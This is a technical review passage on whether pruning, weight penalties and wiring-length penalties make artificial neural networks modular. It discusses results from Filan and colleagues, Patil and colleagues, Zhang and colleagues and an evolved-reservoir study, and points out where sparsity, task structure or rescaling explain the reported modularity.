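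Sparsity doesn't explain all of the modularity, because the gap between the digit networks and their shuffled versions grew from 0.14 to 0.30. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), tested this by shuffling only the surviving weights and leaving the links in place. These networks were more modular than fully shuffled ones, so pruning had deleted links in places that favoured modules. The trained networks were more modular still, so the strengths of the remaining links also mattered.

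These networks are still not modular in the everyday sense. The n-cut of the pruned digit networks is almost ten standard deviations below that of their shuffled versions, but the difference is only 3%. In an average group, about 74% of the connection strength still leads outside the group. Even with 90% of the links gone, neurons have about 44 links on average, and a large random graph of that degree would have a Q of only about 0.15.

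### Tasks with and without separate parts

Filan and colleagues also trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks stayed at the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. Pruning still lowered their n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34, but the shuffled networks had the same n-cut, so sparsity accounts for all the modularity that pruning adds when a network learns nothing.

With only 3,000 random images and longer training, the networks without dropout memorised every label. Their modularity exceeded that of their shuffled versions by 0.41, compared with 0.30 for the digit networks. Random labels have no separate parts for modules to match, so an excess over shuffled networks is not by itself evidence of functional modularity. Some of the excess may reflect differences in node degree, which this kind of shuffle doesn't preserve. The result contrasts with Espinosa-Soto's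 gene networks, which were slightly less modular than their shuffled versions when selection favoured a single pattern.

Comparing two tasks at the same density is a better test of task structure. Filan and colleagues placed two digits side by side in one image. In one version, the two digits always matched and the network had to identify the digit, so it could use either half. In the other, the digits were random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it needed both halves and might benefit from processing each one separately.

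After pruning, the n-cut of the networks for the sum task was 0.72 below that of their shuffled versions, compared with 0.11 for the matching digits. Both sets of networks had 10% of their links, so density can't explain the difference. With clothing in place of digits, the gaps were 0.41 for the sum task and 0.35 for the matching images, and the raw n-cut was slightly lower for the matching images. The networks learned the clothing sums less well (72% accuracy on new images, against 94% for digits), which may be why the difference between the gaps was small. The n-cut doesn't show whether the groups separated the left image from the right.

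### When a weight penalty reduces modularity

On the digit task, the L1 penalty had the opposite effect to the one the sparsity explanation predicts. After pruning, networks trained with the penalty were less modular than those trained without it, with an n-cut of 10.06 compared with 8.88, although both kinds had the same share of links and about the same accuracy. Pruning made the penalised networks less modular, raising their n-cut from 9.06.

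Their shuffled versions scored only 2.72, so the same weights in random positions would have formed nearly separate groups. This is probably because the penalty leaves a few strong weights among many tiny ones. A few strong weights scattered at random mostly end up in small separate fragments, as in a random graph with less than one link per node. A working network can't look like that, because its strong weights have to join up to carry a signal from the image to the answer. Networks that solve the task are not highly modular even though random networks with the same weights are, and this is how the weak step in the sparsity explanation can fail.

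The outcome was different on a task with shared parts. Each network received two numbers, x and y, and had to calculate 512 polynomials, all sums of the same few terms, such as x² and xy². It could therefore calculate each term separately and then combine them. With an L1 penalty and pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 6.67, compared with 8.47 for their shuffled versions.

The type of network mattered too. Filan and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. After pruning, small networks trained on digits were less modular than their shuffled versions (10.46 against 10.03). A larger one trained with dropout on colour photographs was much more modular than its shuffled versions (6.34 against 7.98). Without any pruning, six large image-recognition networks were each more modular than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions, though for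 three of them the difference was only about 1%. Modularity can therefore slightly exceed chance without sparsity, as it did in Espinosa-Soto's dense gene networks.

The starting weights can matter more than any of this. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags before training, then multiplied the starting weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and those between neurons with different tags by 0.6. After ordinary training and pruning on digits, these networks had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with the same density and almost the same accuracy. Much more modular solutions therefore exist at this density, but ordinary training and pruning don't find them from the usual starting weights. Because the tags were random, there is no reason to expect the extra modularity to match anything in the task.

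### Whether pruned networks recover known sub-tasks

In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) used tasks whose parts they knew in advance. In the simplest, two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the other two outputs only on the last two inputs. They measured how strongly each input was linked to each output by multiplying the sizes of the weights along each path between them and adding up the products.

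Before pruning, only networks with a single hidden layer separated the two halves of the task. In dense networks with two or three hidden layers, the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were not significantly weaker than those between related ones. After pruning, these deeper networks separated the two halves too. The deeper dense networks may have relied on positive and negative paths that cancelled out, like the dense solutions in the matrix model, but the measure of path strength ignores signs, so it can't show this.

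Their pruning procedure removes the least useful hidden units, retrains the network, and repeats this for as long as accuracy stays at the original level. It then does the same for links, starting with the weakest. Neither stage has a fixed target density. Removing links alone wasn't enough when many outputs shared a densely connected part, because the networks spread that part over too many units. A penalty that only counts links could miss such parts for the same reason.

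In a larger test, networks received two handwritten digits and had to identify both. In 33 of 36 trials, the pruned network consisted of two completely separate modules. Patil and colleagues didn't compare these networks with shuffled ones, but chance is an implausible explanation for the split. If 20 pixels from each image kept their links, randomly assigning each of the 40 pixels to one of two groups would separate the images about once in 550 billion tries.

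The modules come from the task, as with the Arrowbot whose sensors are on their own segments, because naming two unrelated digits needs no links between the halves. When Patil and colleagues made two sub-tasks share more inputs, their method found the separate parts less often, and the units in the middle layers often merged into one module. The pruning procedure was the same, so the task must have caused the change.

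Even a task with clear parts doesn't always produce matching modules. In another test, networks read two digits and then calculated three logical functions of them. The pruned networks usually had a module for each function, but only the deeper networks had a separate module for each digit. Units in the middle layers often formed a single module, however deep the network was. Patil and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have been deep enough to capture the task's structure, even though they solved it with high accuracy.

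### Length penalties with a fixed number of links

As in the retina networks, a penalty on connection length could raise modularity either by removing links or by replacing long ones with short ones. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues applied physical constraints to a very simplified model of the brain, which then developed features of real brains, including modularity, according to *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023), an announcement from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) found that a stronger wiring penalty made recurrent networks sparser, shortened their links and made them more modular. That is consistent with the sparsity explanation, but because the first two changes happened together, it can't show whether the sparsity or the shorter links produced the modules.

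Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, separated the two changes by keeping the number of links constant. Their recurrent networks had 131 units at random points on a circle and, in the examples they show, 1,500 links, a density of about 9%. During training, an algorithm repeatedly deleted links and added the same number elsewhere, favouring short ones. The networks had to recognise human activities such as walking and lying down.

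As Zhang and colleagues strengthened the length penalty, Q rose considerably. It peaked near the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy, then fell along with accuracy. The number of links never changed, so sparsity can't explain the rise.

Short links can produce a high modularity score (Q). A random graph with 131 nodes and 1,500 links would have a Q of about 0.18. A ring of 131 nodes, each linked to its 11 nearest neighbours on either side, has slightly fewer links but a Q of about 0.57. The ring's Q is highest when it is divided into four or five groups, and the penalised network that Zhang and colleagues show has four modules. Those modules could therefore largely reflect the units' positions on the circle.

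To test whether the modules also had different functions, Zhang and colleagues deleted one module at a time and measured the effect on seven categories of activity. In networks trained with the penalty, the damage varied more across categories and across modules, and the differences were significant for all three rewiring algorithms. This suggests that the modules were somewhat specialised. However, the networks trained without the penalty divided into more modules, so each module was smaller on average and deleting it did less damage. Deleting random groups of equal size would have been a fairer comparison.

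Learning a task can also move a network away from the wiring that a length penalty favours. Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, trained networks of 100 units on a memory task, with a penalty based on the distances between regions of the human brain. The wiring came to resemble the brain's layout while accuracy was still 0%, then lost some of that resemblance as the networks learned the task. Brain-like features of the wiring emerged as performance improved, which suggests the penalty alone didn't produce them. But the comparison with the brain's layout measures geometry, not modularity.

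### Evolved reservoirs whose cost fell

*Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (June 2026) reports that connection cost more than halved in its evolved reservoirs, mostly in the first 20 generations, while modularity (Q) stayed near zero. This looks like a counterexample to the idea that fewer connections generally mean more modularity.

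The intermediate modularity that the paper reports, a narrow band centred on 0.44, comes from rescaling. Raw Q values ranged from −0.028 to 0.036, and the paper rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, which puts a Q of zero at 0.44. The reservoirs were hardly modular at any point, so there is no sign that an intermediate level of modularity helps prediction.

The fall in cost also doesn't show that the reservoirs lost links. The cost is the sum of total connection strength, density and the average path length between units, and total strength can fall while every link stays in place. Each reservoir's weights are random positive numbers, rescaled to give the weight matrix a chosen largest eigenvalue, which affects how long activity lasts in the network. In such a matrix, the largest eigenvalue is close to the summed strength of a unit's incoming links, averaged across units. Total strength is therefore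 roughly the chosen eigenvalue times the number of units, regardless of the number of links. Smaller reservoirs or a lower eigenvalue would reduce total strength without making the network sparser.

Selection couldn't build modules either, because it couldn't keep or remove particular links. It acted on five settings: the number of units, the average number of links per unit, the eigenvalue, the strength of the input and a setting for training the output. The program then wired each reservoir at random. Selection could have made these networks sparser, but any modularity would have come from chance clusters.

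Label propagation, the method used to find groups, would probably also have missed chance clusters. Each unit repeatedly adopts the most common label among its neighbours. In a well-connected random network, one label usually spreads to every unit, leaving a single group and a Q of zero. An algorithm that searched for the division with the highest Q would have found positive values in the same networks, and higher values in those with fewer links per unit.
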